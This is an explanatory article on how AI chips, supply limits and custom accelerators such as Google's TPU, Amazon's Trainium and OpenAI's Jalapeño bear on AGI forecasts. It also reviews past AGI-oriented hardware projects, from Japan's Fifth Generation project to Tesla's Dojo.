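# AI hardware and AGI timelines: custom chip projects, supply limits, and whether they delay or speed up general intelligence

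## What is AI hardware, and how does it enter a forecast of AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. AI hardware is the machinery such a system would need: specialised chips and their memory, the data centres that house them and the power plants that supply them. Hardware matters to forecasts of AGI because much of AI's progress has come from using more compute, meaning the amount of calculation available or used. Engineers measure compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as one multiplication) and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the AI research group Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold every year since 2020.

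If more compute brings better AI, a shortage of chips should delay AGI and a better chip should bring it closer. Developers spend as though compute matters. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports, from the company's share prospectus of October 2026, that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has committed at least $542 billion to future compute and infrastructure. That sum reflects what one company believes it needs, but a forecaster can't tell from it how many months a shortfall of a million chips would delay AGI. Any such estimate depends first on which event the forecaster is trying to date.

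### The target of the forecast

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), sets out eight definitions of AGI in current use. Some compare machines with typical workers, some with the best expert in every field, and one is based on economic effects as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey that the review cites, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

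Sarma and colleagues also distinguish a capability's first appearance, probably inside the company that developed it, from its wide use and its effects on society. A developer might train the first AGI in a handful of data centres, but running enough copies to do a large part of the world's office work would take far more chips.

Nobody can directly measure how close a system is to doing "most intellectual work", so forecasters use proxies. A common one is the time horizon, introduced in March 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI agent, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, it was about 2 hours 17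 minutes.

METR cautions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a time horizon of eight hours would not mean AI can do every job. The tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. The people whose times set the baseline also lack the background knowledge of someone already doing the job. The tasks are becoming too easy for AI models as well, and since May 2026 METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Correcting one statistical mistake that spring lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

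Other forecasts estimate when AI research will be automated. METR (2026) describes one by a member of its staff, which estimates the time until AI does nearly all AI research and development. This proxy for AGI matters for hardware because AI systems that could do the research might improve their successors without waiting for new chips. It is a narrower target than AGI, and the two may arrive at different times.

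### From the chip to the power plant

Training or running an AI model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and an accelerator is a chip designed to do many of those multiplications at once. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, performs up to about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second at 16-bit precision. Analysts measure a stock of mixed chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total peak speed.

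Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). At tape-out, the designers send the finished files to a factory, nearly always one owned by the Taiwanese company TSMC. The factory builds many copies of the design on a wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimetres across. Each copy becomes a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. A fast die would sit idle while waiting for data, so stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit right beside it. HBM is the chip's most expensive component, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Advanced packaging, which TSMC calls CoWoS in its own version, then joins the dies and memory into one unit. Logic wafers, HBM and packaging have all been in tight supply since 2023, according to Epoch AI's data on chip components.

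Peak arithmetic speed doesn't measure memory or the links between chips, which can matter more when a model is answering users than during training. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to November 2026, while plain compute capacity grew 2.6 times. A forecaster who counted only H100-equivalents would have missed much of that gain.

Large models need many chips that exchange data constantly, so engineers pack the chips close together. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes an Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, that holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts. An ordinary data centre rack draws about 10. Fans can't remove all the Nvidia rack's heat, so liquid coolant flows through metal plates on its chips.

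A data centre is a group of buildings full of such racks, with networking, cooling and power equipment around them. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needs about $32 billion and two years of construction. It starts on gas turbines at the site and connects to the grid later. Data centres of this kind typically keep diesel generators for emergencies. Epoch AI estimates the power that whole sites need by multiplying the power rating of their chips by 2.5. On that basis, all the AI chips that the main manufacturers had sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts.

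The compute that comes out of all this is a simple product:

compute = number of chips × peak speed of each × share of peak reached in practice × running time

A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 30% of peak performance does about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP a day. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took around 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, so this cluster would need about 195 days to perform that much computation.

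### GPUs and custom chips

The graphics processing unit, or GPU, was originally designed for drawing images but also suits AI. Programmers can make it run almost any calculation that splits into parallel pieces, and Nvidia and AMD sell theirs to outside customers. A custom chip, or ASIC, is an accelerator for a narrower range of work, and the company that designs it often uses it too. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are the main examples. A designer who knows the workload can leave out unnecessary circuits and use the silicon and electricity for the rest. The risk is that researchers change their methods and the chip no longer suits them.

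The other attraction of custom chips is that they may save money. A GPU buyer pays a price that includes the seller's profit, whereas Epoch AI values a TPU at what Google pays supply partners such as Broadcom. When Anthropic announced a larger Trainium deal, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, promised "high performance at significantly lower cost", though Amazon was the seller and had an interest in promoting the chips. Nvidia still supplied over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025.

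TSMC makes Google's and Amazon's custom chips as well as Nvidia's GPUs, and all of them use HBM from the same few makers. A new custom chip may therefore give its owner more compute per dollar without increasing the world's supply of wafers. Developers can also use more than one kind of chip. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and the prospectus that Forlini describes mentions a software layer, developed over years, that assigns each job to a suitable chip.

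### Three uses of compute

Developers divide their chips among training, experiments and inference. Training compute goes into the final run that produces a released model. Experimental compute goes into the research before that run, which includes testing ideas at small scale, generating synthetic data and training models that are never released. Inference compute runs trained models for customers or the developer's own staff.

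Public discussion tends to focus on the final training run, which accounts for a minority of spending on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated its share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, when the company spent about $5 billion on research compute. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had just published accounts, they found 22.6% and 12.3%. These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP may differ because experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do. Final-run compute can also fall while total research compute rises. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, yet Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2025 at $9 billion.

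Inference takes much of the rest. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Using press reports, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training and $2.7 billion on inference that year.

A shortage of compute would hurt progress in several ways. With less training compute, a developer gets a weaker model from the same methods. With less experimental compute, researchers test fewer ideas and find better methods more slowly. Inference compute also affects capability. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Inference also earns the revenue that pays for more chips, and once AI agents do research,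 it determines how many of them can work at a time. Since many chips can serve more than one purpose, a surge in customer demand can take capacity away from research.

### How compute grows

One piece of arithmetic links money, chips and compute:

growth in new compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

Compute per dollar is a better guide for forecasting AGI than the price of a chip. Nvidia's top chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and the H100 cost $34,000 in 2022, but the H100 did seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

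Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts annual growth in spending by the largest cloud companies at about 70% and annual improvement in chip cost-effectiveness at about 30%. Together, these rates make the new compute added each year about 2.2 times the previous year's (1.7 × 1.3). On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for two-thirds of that growth. The yearly multiple would fall to 1.7 if chips stopped improving and to 1.3 if spending stopped growing.

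The 30% annual gain in cost-effectiveness is a long-run figure. Epoch AI measured gains of 49% a year since 2023, which would raise the product to about 2.5, the same as the growth it observes in the computing power of chips sold. Those gains came in a burst as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so the lower figure is safer for a long projection. The calculation is also imprecise because spending includes buildings and power equipment, while cost-effectiveness refers to chips alone. If chips' share of spending changes, the result will be off.

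If spending on AI chips stopped rising, the stock of compute would keep growing for years, though more slowly, because each year's purchases add to the chips already in use. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the stock tripled that year, so roughly 13 million of them were new. If spending had then stayed flat while chips became 30% more cost-effective, buyers would have added about 17 million more in 2026. The stock would have grown to nearly 1.9 times its size, ignoring chips that wear out.

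Developers also get more out of the same chips by improving their algorithms and data. Effective compute puts both on one scale:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic gain

Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the FLOP needed to reach the same result to about a third each year, which counts as a threefold gain. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so effective compute grows about fifteenfold. Multiplying the two rates assumes they are independent, which is doubtful because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips.

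Many forecasts of AGI consist mainly of a guess at how much effective compute it requires and a projection of when developers will have that much. Hardware can change the forecast date through how many chips manufacturers make and developers can power, how good each chip is, and how efficiently software uses them.

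## What became of earlier machines built for general intelligence?

For more than forty years, governments and companies have built specialized machines in the hope of bringing general intelligence closer. Many designers built the hardware around a theory of how intelligence works, for example through logical deduction or the firing of neurons. None of the machines has produced AGI. The reasons matter to forecasters because the next specialized chip will face many of the same difficulties.

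### Machines for logic and for Lisp

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer project, a ten-year programme to build a machine with the speed of a supercomputer and a platform for future AI. The designers chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. One rule might be that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z. Given a list of parents and their children, the computer searches for grandparents. Such searches split into branches, and the designers expected a machine with many processors to explore the branches at the same time.

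The Japanese ministry spent more than ¥50 billion on its project. The US Department of Defense responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed to achieve machine intelligence within ten years and spent $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on work ranging from chip manufacture to AI software. The Japanese project produced parallel machines and much research on parallel logic languages, but it failed commercially, and ordinary workstations overtook its special processors.

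American AI researchers of the time worked mostly in Lisp, a language whose programs constantly create and discard small linked lists and check the types of their data. Ordinary computers did this slowly. A Lisp machine had circuits that checked data types as the program ran and helped to reclaim discarded memory. By 1979 a project led by Richard Greenblatt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had built more than 30. Greenblatt's company LMI, its rival Symbolics, Texas Instruments and Xerox all later sold their own, and perhaps 7,000 existed by 1988. They were tools for AI programmers rather than designs for a mind, but their market depended on the belief that Lisp programs would lead to intelligent machines.

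LMI went bankrupt in 1987. Lucid, a software company founded in 1984, sold a Lisp programming environment for Sun's workstations, which gave programmers much of what a Lisp machine offered, but on cheaper hardware. Symbolics closed in 1996. In July 2026, a successor company released a version of Symbolics' operating system, Genera, that runs on standard Intel-compatible, Arm and Apple processors.

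Danny Hillis, also at MIT, developed the Connection Machine with AI in mind. The CM-2 of 1987 had up to 65,536 processors, each handling one bit at a time, and together they reached 2.5 billion FLOP per second. The manufacturer, Thinking Machines, sold at least 70 machines in the series and went bankrupt in 1994.

### Chips that copy neurons

Neuromorphic engineers take the brain's physical design as their model. In an ordinary neural network, each artificial neuron passes on a number at every step, and the chip usually does the multiplication even when that number is zero. A spiking neuron instead keeps a running total, its potential, and updates it like this:

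new potential = leak × old potential + weights of the connections that just carried a spike

The leak is a number slightly below 1, so old input fades. When the potential passes a threshold, the neuron sends out its own spike and the potential resets. A neuron that receives no spikes needs almost no computation. Oliver Rhodes, a neuromorphic researcher at the University of Manchester, told Scallan (2026), in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing*, that designers therefore put processors to sleep until a spike arrives. They also keep each piece of data close to the processor that uses it, which saves the energy of moving it to and from separate memory chips.

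The saving depends on how few neurons spike. If 2% spike at each step, the chip handles about a fiftieth of the connections that a dense calculation would, and if they all spike, the advantage disappears. Rhodes also acknowledged that the hardware restricts which algorithms a programmer can run. Training is awkward too, because modern AI models learn by calculating how a slight change in each weight would alter the error. A spike either happens or doesn't, so a slight change usually alters nothing. Researchers work around this by treating the threshold as a smooth curve during training.

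IBM built TrueNorth, a spiking chip, in 2014. Its 2023 successor, NorthPole, kept the memory beside the processors but went back to ordinary neural-network arithmetic. Intel has continued to build spiking chips. *Mainstream AI workloads too resource-hungry?* (Pereira, 2024) describes Intel's Hala Point system, which links 1,152 Loihi 2 research chips and can simulate about 1.15 billion neurons, a little over 1% of the number in a human brain.

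SpiNNaker2 has gone furthest towards becoming a commercial product, and TechPowerUp lists Sandia National Laboratories in the United States among its first customers. It grew out of the Human Brain Project, a billion-euro EU-funded research programme. Each chip has 152 small Arm processor cores, and a board holds 48 chips. In October 2026, SpiNNcloud, the Dresden company that sells the system, changed its name to Sparxity (2026). It now markets "sparse-native" computing, meaning hardware that skips unnecessary calculations.

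That month the company also announced an installation at Germany's Jülich Supercomputing Centre. *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* (Peddie, 2026) gives its size as 656,640 cores, which works out at 4,320 chips on 90 boards. By December the company had built 70,000 chips, deployed 12 racks, gained 30 customers and raised $90 million, according to *Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems* (Peddie, 2026). OpenAI spent more than fifty times that $90 million on research compute in 2024 alone. Sparxity is now expanding into inference for mainstream AI models, where it will have to compete with GPUs on the work they do best.

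### A machine with more parameters than the brain

In March 2022, the founders of the British chip company Graphcore promised to build a machine by 2024 that would "surpass the parametric capacity of the brain" (Toon and Knowles, 2022, *Graphcore announces roadmap to Ultra Intelligence AI Supercomputer*). They called it the Good computer after Jack Good, the mathematician who wrote about ultra-intelligent machines in 1965. It was meant to perform more than 10^19 FLOP per second, hold up to 4 petabytes in memory and support AI models with 500 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. It was expected to cost about $120 million.

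Knowles explained the reasoning to AIwire (2022). The brain has hundreds of trillions of synaptic weights, while the largest neural networks of the time had around a trillion parameters, so they would have to grow by two or three orders of magnitude to match it. Knowles admitted that the company didn't know exactly what a machine would need to surpass the brain.

Storing 500 trillion parameters is easier than training them. A common rule puts the cost of training a dense model at six FLOP per parameter for every token, a word or piece of a word, in the training data. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens in 2020. With the same amount of text, a model of 500 trillion parameters would need 9 × 10^26 FLOP:

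6 × (5 × 10^14 parameters) × (3 × 10^11 tokens) = 9 × 10^26 FLOP

At its peak speed of 10^19 FLOP per second, the Good computer would take nearly three years to do this computation, and at 30% of that speed it would take more than nine. A sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, would need less computation. The announcement covered the machine's capacity to hold a brain-sized model, but not how anyone would train the model or whether it would be intelligent.

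Graphcore did not deliver the machine in 2024. SoftBank bought the company that July for a reported $500 million to $600 million, according to Turing Post. That was less than Graphcore had raised from investors and far below its former valuation of $2.8 billion. It remains a SoftBank subsidiary and received another $457 million from SoftBank in 2026. The low sale price suggests that Graphcore ran short of customers well before it could test whether greater size would produce intelligence.

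### The AGI board

In spring 2023, SingularityNET, an organisation led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, announced an "AGI board" to be developed with a small chip company called Simuli (SingularityNET, 2023). Goertzel's software framework, OpenCog Hyperon, stores knowledge as a metagraph, a network whose links can connect to other links as well as to items. Much of its reasoning consists of searching this network for patterns. GPUs are poorly suited to this because the search jumps between scattered places in memory.

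The partners planned a chip to do the searching in hardware. It would combine breadth-first search, which checks all of an item's neighbours before going further, with depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before turning back. The board would pair this chip with another from Simuli, meant to process complex patterns with fewer processors. Goertzel said in Silicon Semiconductor's *SingularityNET and Simuli.ai partner* that the core of AGI was the right architecture and algorithms, but without suitable hardware "even the best mathematics and software can't run efficiently enough".

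In October 2023 the pattern-matching chip was still "in the early stages of development", according to *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023). There is no public sign that it was manufactured. LA Weekly's promotional profile of Simuli's chief executive, *Rachel St. Clair and Simuli Combine Human Mind with Hyperdimensional Computing*, gives 2027 as the release date for a data-compression and computing product and doesn't mention the board.

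Goertzel's group has meanwhile turned to hardware it can buy. Its partnership with the chip company Tenstorrent starts with Tenstorrent's existing products, and the two plan to design AGI chips together in the last of three phases. According to Live Science's *New supercomputing network could lead to AGI, scientists hope*, the group's planned supercomputer includes Nvidia GPUs and AMD processors.

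### Tesla's Dojo

Tesla built Dojo for a narrower purpose, training the software that drives its cars, and wanted to depend less on Nvidia. The first version joined 25 D1 processors into a wafer-sized unit with 11 gigabytes of SRAM, which is very fast memory on the processor itself. SRAM takes up so much silicon that a chip has room for only a little of it. The weights of a trillion-parameter model at 16-bit precision fill 2,000 gigabytes, so holding them entirely in SRAM would take more than 180 of these units.

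Tesla's Dojo went into production at TSMC in July 2023, and the head of the project had left by December, Fortune (2023) reported. In August 2025 Tesla closed Dojo and disbanded the team. Jacobs reports in *Tesla restarts Dojo AI project after shutdown* that the project's next leader, Peter Bannon, was leaving and about twenty engineers had already left. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, explained in a post reproduced by TechNews that it made no sense to "divide its resources and scale two quite different AI chip designs". Tesla already had a line of inference chips for its cars, and Musk expected later versions to be good enough for training.

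Musk reversed the decision five months later, in January 2026. He announced that work on a third Dojo would start because the car chip, AI5, was in good shape, and said that the new version would be for "space-based AI compute", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Reboots Tesla’s Dojo Chip With Shift to Space-Based AI*. Tesla described the design in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding* reports that Dojo 3 no longer relies on SRAM and combines several smaller dies with stacked HBM. It now resembles the leading GPUs and needs the same scarce memory. Tesla gave no speed, memory size or completion date, according to ServerNews' *Tesla сообщила о планах по выпуску ИИ-ускорителей SI и Dojo 3* (2026).

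### The hardware lottery

Perhaps some of these ideas were never tested fairly. Hooker (2020) calls it a "hardware lottery" when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. An idea that suits existing chips gives good results early. Those results attract researchers and money, and chip designers then build the next generation around it. An idea that needs a different machine has to run slowly and at small scale, so it looks like a failure and its supporters can't raise the money to build that machine. Hooker argues that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to pursue ideas that don't suit them.

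Neural networks are the best evidence for this. Researchers had worked on them for decades before 2012, when AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained on two gaming GPUs, beat its rivals by a wide margin. It was luck that a graphics chip suited neural networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that accelerators tuned for transformers, the design behind most language models, might now hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several steps. Text diffusion is a rather weak example, since many text-diffusion models are themselves transformers and run on the same GPUs. A network of spiking neurons or a metagraph would be a much better example of a design held back by the available hardware.

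If hardware had been the main obstacle to logic programming, however, the approach should have recovered as computers improved. An H100 does about 400,000 times as many operations per second as a CM-2, though at lower precision. Logic programs can't use most of that speed because they branch and jump around memory, but the ordinary processors that suit them have become thousands of times faster since the early 1990s. Programs built from hand-written rules still haven't come close to general intelligence. Their main difficulty was that people had to write down the knowledge, which faster chips don't help with. A defender could reply that logic programming also missed decades of investment and talent. Hooker's argument is hard to prove or refute because nobody can rerun history.

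The wrong algorithm can't explain Graphcore or Dojo, whose chips ran the same kinds of neural network as everyone else's. Nor did Lisp machines lack software. Theirs was good enough that people still maintain it, and its quality didn't save them once similar tools ran on cheaper computers. For these projects the pace of general-purpose chips is a better explanation, and it is possible to put rough numbers on it:

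years of lead = ln(initial advantage) ÷ ln(yearly improvement of rival chips)

If rival chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, a tenfold advantage lasts 8.8 years and a threefold advantage lasts 4.2. Development time uses up part of that lead, so a team that starts with a threefold advantage on paper and takes three years to reach customers has about fourteen months left. It can stay ahead only by paying for a new design every couple of years, which requires steady sales. Nvidia had gamers to pay for its early chips, while Graphcore and the Lisp machine companies depended on a much smaller market.

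Software makes it harder for these chips to reach a larger market. A buyer who already has working GPU programs must rewrite or at least retest them for an unfamiliar chip, and few will do so for a modest saving. Switching to spiking chips is hardest because the buyer may need a new algorithm as well as a new program. The AGI board failed, or at least stalled, before it faced these problems. Nobody has made its chip, so the chip can't be used to test whether the algorithm was right.

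*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) objects that algorithms also influence hardware. Researchers can write algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, such as chips that skip zeros, and so create a market for it. Starting with the algorithms seems more promising than what most of these projects did. Google designed its TPUs for neural networks it was already using, whereas the Fifth Generation engineers and Simuli committed to chips before their methods had proved useful at scale.

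### Could a brain-like design still win?

Some neuromorphic engineers think that conventional chips can't produce AGI at all. Gordon Wilson, who ran the chip company Rain Neuromorphics, told Koetsier in *Building an artificial brain* that brain-like hardware was very likely the only way to get there. Rain's analogue chip used physical components as neurons and synapses instead of simulating them digitally, so Wilson had a commercial interest in the claim. The claim has since become weaker, because much of METR's set of software tasks is now too easy for models that run on GPUs and TPUs without spiking neurons. The brain shows that spiking hardware can support general intelligence, but it isn't evidence that other hardware can't.

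Brain-like chips could more plausibly make AI much cheaper to run. The brain uses about 20 watts, while an Nvidia rack uses more than 100 kilowatts, some 5,000 times as much. The gap per user is smaller, because one rack serves many users at once. If a rack could do the work of 5,000 people at once, its energy use per worker would already match the brain's.

The measured energy savings come from small tasks. Neuroscience News' *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain’s Emotion Waves* (2026) reports a spiking design that reads emotional states from brain signals in 18 microseconds with 97.5% less energy than standard models. Such results may not carry over to large language models. Antipov (2026), in *Роботам и дронам нужен не философ, а рефлекс*, says neuromorphic chips are strongest in sensors that watch for hours while almost nothing happens, and less suited to multiplying giant matrices quickly,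 as a large language model requires. Developers have also adopted part of the brain's approach on ordinary accelerators, by training models that activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

Lower energy use would also save less money than the ratio suggests. An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1.75 kilowatts including cooling and the rest of the site. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, five years of continuous running costs about $6,100, compared with $34,000 for the chip in 2022. A rival chip at the same price that used no electricity would therefore cut the combined cost of chip and power by about 15%. The gain would be larger for a developer that can't get a bigger power connection, because it could run more computation on each megawatt.

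*Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years on a new architecture modelled on the brain, possibly a neuromorphic one. On that schedule, it would be ready between 2036 and 2041. It could bring AGI forward only if developers had not already reached AGI by then with the kinds of chips they buy now.

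## How much does a chip designed by an AI developer gain?

OpenAI designed its first chip, Jalapeño, to run existing kinds of language model faster and on less electricity than Nvidia's GPUs. OpenAI (2026) unveiled the chip in June 2026 with Broadcom, which helped prepare the design for manufacturing. The test results OpenAI published in August are detailed enough to support a rough estimate of what a developer gains by designing its own hardware.

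Jalapeño is for inference only. OpenAI will keep training its models with chips from Nvidia and other suppliers, and it has no plans to sell Jalapeño to other companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

### Why memory limits inference

A language model answers a request in two phases. During prefill it processes the whole prompt at once, so each weight that the chip fetches from memory serves thousands of tokens, and the speed of arithmetic is usually the limit. During decode it writes the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before, so the chip has to fetch the weights again for every token. For a single user, this sets a ceiling:

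tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

Jalapeño has 216 gigabytes of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, and can read it at up to 15.4 terabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, has about 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. Stored at 8 bits each, those weights take up 37 gigabytes, so one chip could produce at most about 416 tokens per second for one user:

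15,400 gigabytes per second ÷ 37 gigabytes per token ≈ 416 tokens per second

Storing each weight in 4 bits halves the data the chip must read for each token and doubles the maximum speed to about 832 tokens per second. At that precision, fetching the weights for one token takes 1.2 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 5.5 microseconds at the chip's peak speed. With a single user, the arithmetic circuits would therefore be idle more than 99% of the time.

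Operators therefore serve many users together, so that the chip fetches a weight once and applies it to everyone's next token. On these figures, the arithmetic would take as long as fetching the weights at around 220 simultaneous users. The real number is higher for a model like R1 because different tokens use different parts of the model, so the chip has to fetch more weights. Large batches produce more tokens per watt, but each user waits longer.

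Speculative decoding is another way around the ceiling. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them in one pass. When the predictions are right, one reading of the weights yields several tokens.

Real systems run well below the ceiling. In OpenAI's tests, R1 reached 700 tokens per second for one user. It ran on more than one chip because the model takes up about 335 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) describes set-ups that split a model across eight chips and later across 32. With eight, the ceiling would be about 6,700 tokens per second, roughly ten times the measured speed. Much of the difference is time spent waiting for chips to exchange partial results and for circuits to finish.

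Jalapeño's designers concentrated on reducing those delays. They divided the chip into 64 slices, each with its own memory nearby, so most data travels only a short distance. The multipliers sit in a grid where the weights stay in place while the data flows past. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* compares this arrangement to Google's TPU. OpenAI's grids also handle smaller tables of numbers than the TPU's, so they waste less capacity when a model's dimensions don't fit neatly.

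### The August tests

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the chip with two Blackwell-generation Nvidia systems. The engineers used InferenceX, a public benchmark from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis that measures the complete process of answering a request. They tested OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, using prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. None of the systems used speculative decoding.

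| Model | Nvidia chip compared | Jalapeño's work per watt at peak throughput | Time to complete a request: Jalapeño and Nvidia | Fastest output for one user: Jalapeño and Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 times | 1.03 s and 1.80 s | 1,459 and 535 tokens/s |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 times | 1.65 s and 5.99 s | 700 and 169 tokens/s |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 times | 1.56 s and 5.31 s | 694 and 182 tokens/s |

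Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia system and completed requests 1.7 to 3.6 times as fast. Memory bandwidth can explain only part of the speedup. Each GB300 chip reads about 8 terabytes per second from memory, a little over half of Jalapeño's rate, yet R1 generated answers four times as fast on Jalapeño. Shorter delays must account for the rest, unless OpenAI spread the model over more chips than the Nvidia system used.

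The result depends heavily on the speed at which the systems are compared. OpenAI calculated that Jalapeño did 104 times as much work per kilowatt as the GB300 system at 169 tokens per second for each user, the fastest the GB300 system could run R1. At that speed, Nvidia's system was serving very few users and wasting most of its capacity, and few operators would run it that way except for customers who pay a lot for speed. The peak-throughput figures are a better guide to how much total work a data centre could do.

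OpenAI divided the results by each chip's power rating: 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Jalapeño never drew more than 550 watts for long during the tests, so dividing by 700 may understate its efficiency. But the ratings exclude host processors and network switches. Shan and colleagues put a complete system of 128 Jalapeño chips at roughly 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. Nvidia's systems need such equipment too, and Jalapeño still did more work per megawatt drawn from the utility in SemiAnalysis's comparison.

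OpenAI gave SemiAnalysis's analysts access that outsiders rarely get, inviting them into the laboratory to watch the benchmark run. They also checked that the models answered a set of mathematics questions as accurately as on Nvidia chips. They were plainly impressed, but they list several reservations. OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and the analysts did not run the full suite themselves. They also did not see results from AgentX, their newer test, which uses long exchanges with many turns. An AI agent may work for hours and return repeatedly to earlier material, so the system has to store and retrieve far more data than for a single question. Some systems that do well on short exchanges do worse on AgentX. The three models were also older and easier to set up than the largest open-weight models available by then.

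The comparison with Blackwell also overstates Jalapeño's advantage. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses HBM4 as Jalapeño does, and was starting to reach customers in August. Against the best public Rubin results, from July, Shan and colleagues found Jalapeño ahead in tokens per megawatt and about level in tokens per dollar. Rubin used speculative decoding in those results and Jalapeño didn't, which suggests that Jalapeño could pull further ahead. But Nvidia's software for Rubin was immature, and both companies can expect improvements.

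OpenAI also says that Jalapeño's advantage was even larger on its own frontier models, but gives no figures. If true, this would matter more than any result in the table, since the chip will mostly run those models.

### Waiting for volume

Shan and colleagues say design work began in mid-2024 and tape-out came in November 2025. OpenAI counts only nine months from initial design to tape-out and credits its own AI models with part of that speed. Neither timeline includes the time needed to mass-produce the chip.

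In August OpenAI had engineering samples of its chip and planned to start deployment by the end of 2026. Axios reported that only a limited number of systems would be in place by then, with more in 2027. By early December OpenAI had not announced that any systems were in service. SemiAnalysis expects production to increase gradually during 2027, with most of the output late in the year, more than three years after work began.

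Shan and colleagues report that the next goal after the first working systems is 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 chips. OpenAI says it had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025, so 100 megawatts would be around a twentieth of that year's capacity, and a smaller share as capacity grows. OpenAI and Broadcom also plan whole data centres at gigawatt scale. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference* reports that the two companies expect Microsoft, one of the data centre partners, to buy 40% of the chips.

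### Other developers' chips

Google has the longest experience with custom chips. It began developing the TPU in 2013 and uses it for both training and inference. With the eighth generation, announced in April 2026, Google split the line into a training chip and an inference chip. According to Tom's Hardware, it has booked Intel to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028. Outside customers also use TPUs. In spring 2026, Anthropic secured about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity, starting in 2027.

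Amazon introduced its first inference chip, Inferentia, in 2018. Its later Trainium chips handle both training and inference. According to Tom's Hardware, Amazon claims that Trainium cuts costs by 30% to 40% on certain workloads compared with equivalent Nvidia hardware. Those savings may not apply to other workloads, because a seller can choose the tasks that suit its chip best.

Microsoft and Meta show that money and an early start don't guarantee a useful chip. Microsoft began its Maia programme around 2019 to supply its own data centres. Meta designed its first MTIA chips mainly for the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see, a much narrower job than running a large language model. Shan and colleagues say that neither programme has got off the ground, even though both companies started long before OpenAI. Both have made chips, so the criticism is probably about volume.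 The analysts sensibly conclude that avoiding Nvidia's profit margin isn't enough if the chip or its software is poor.

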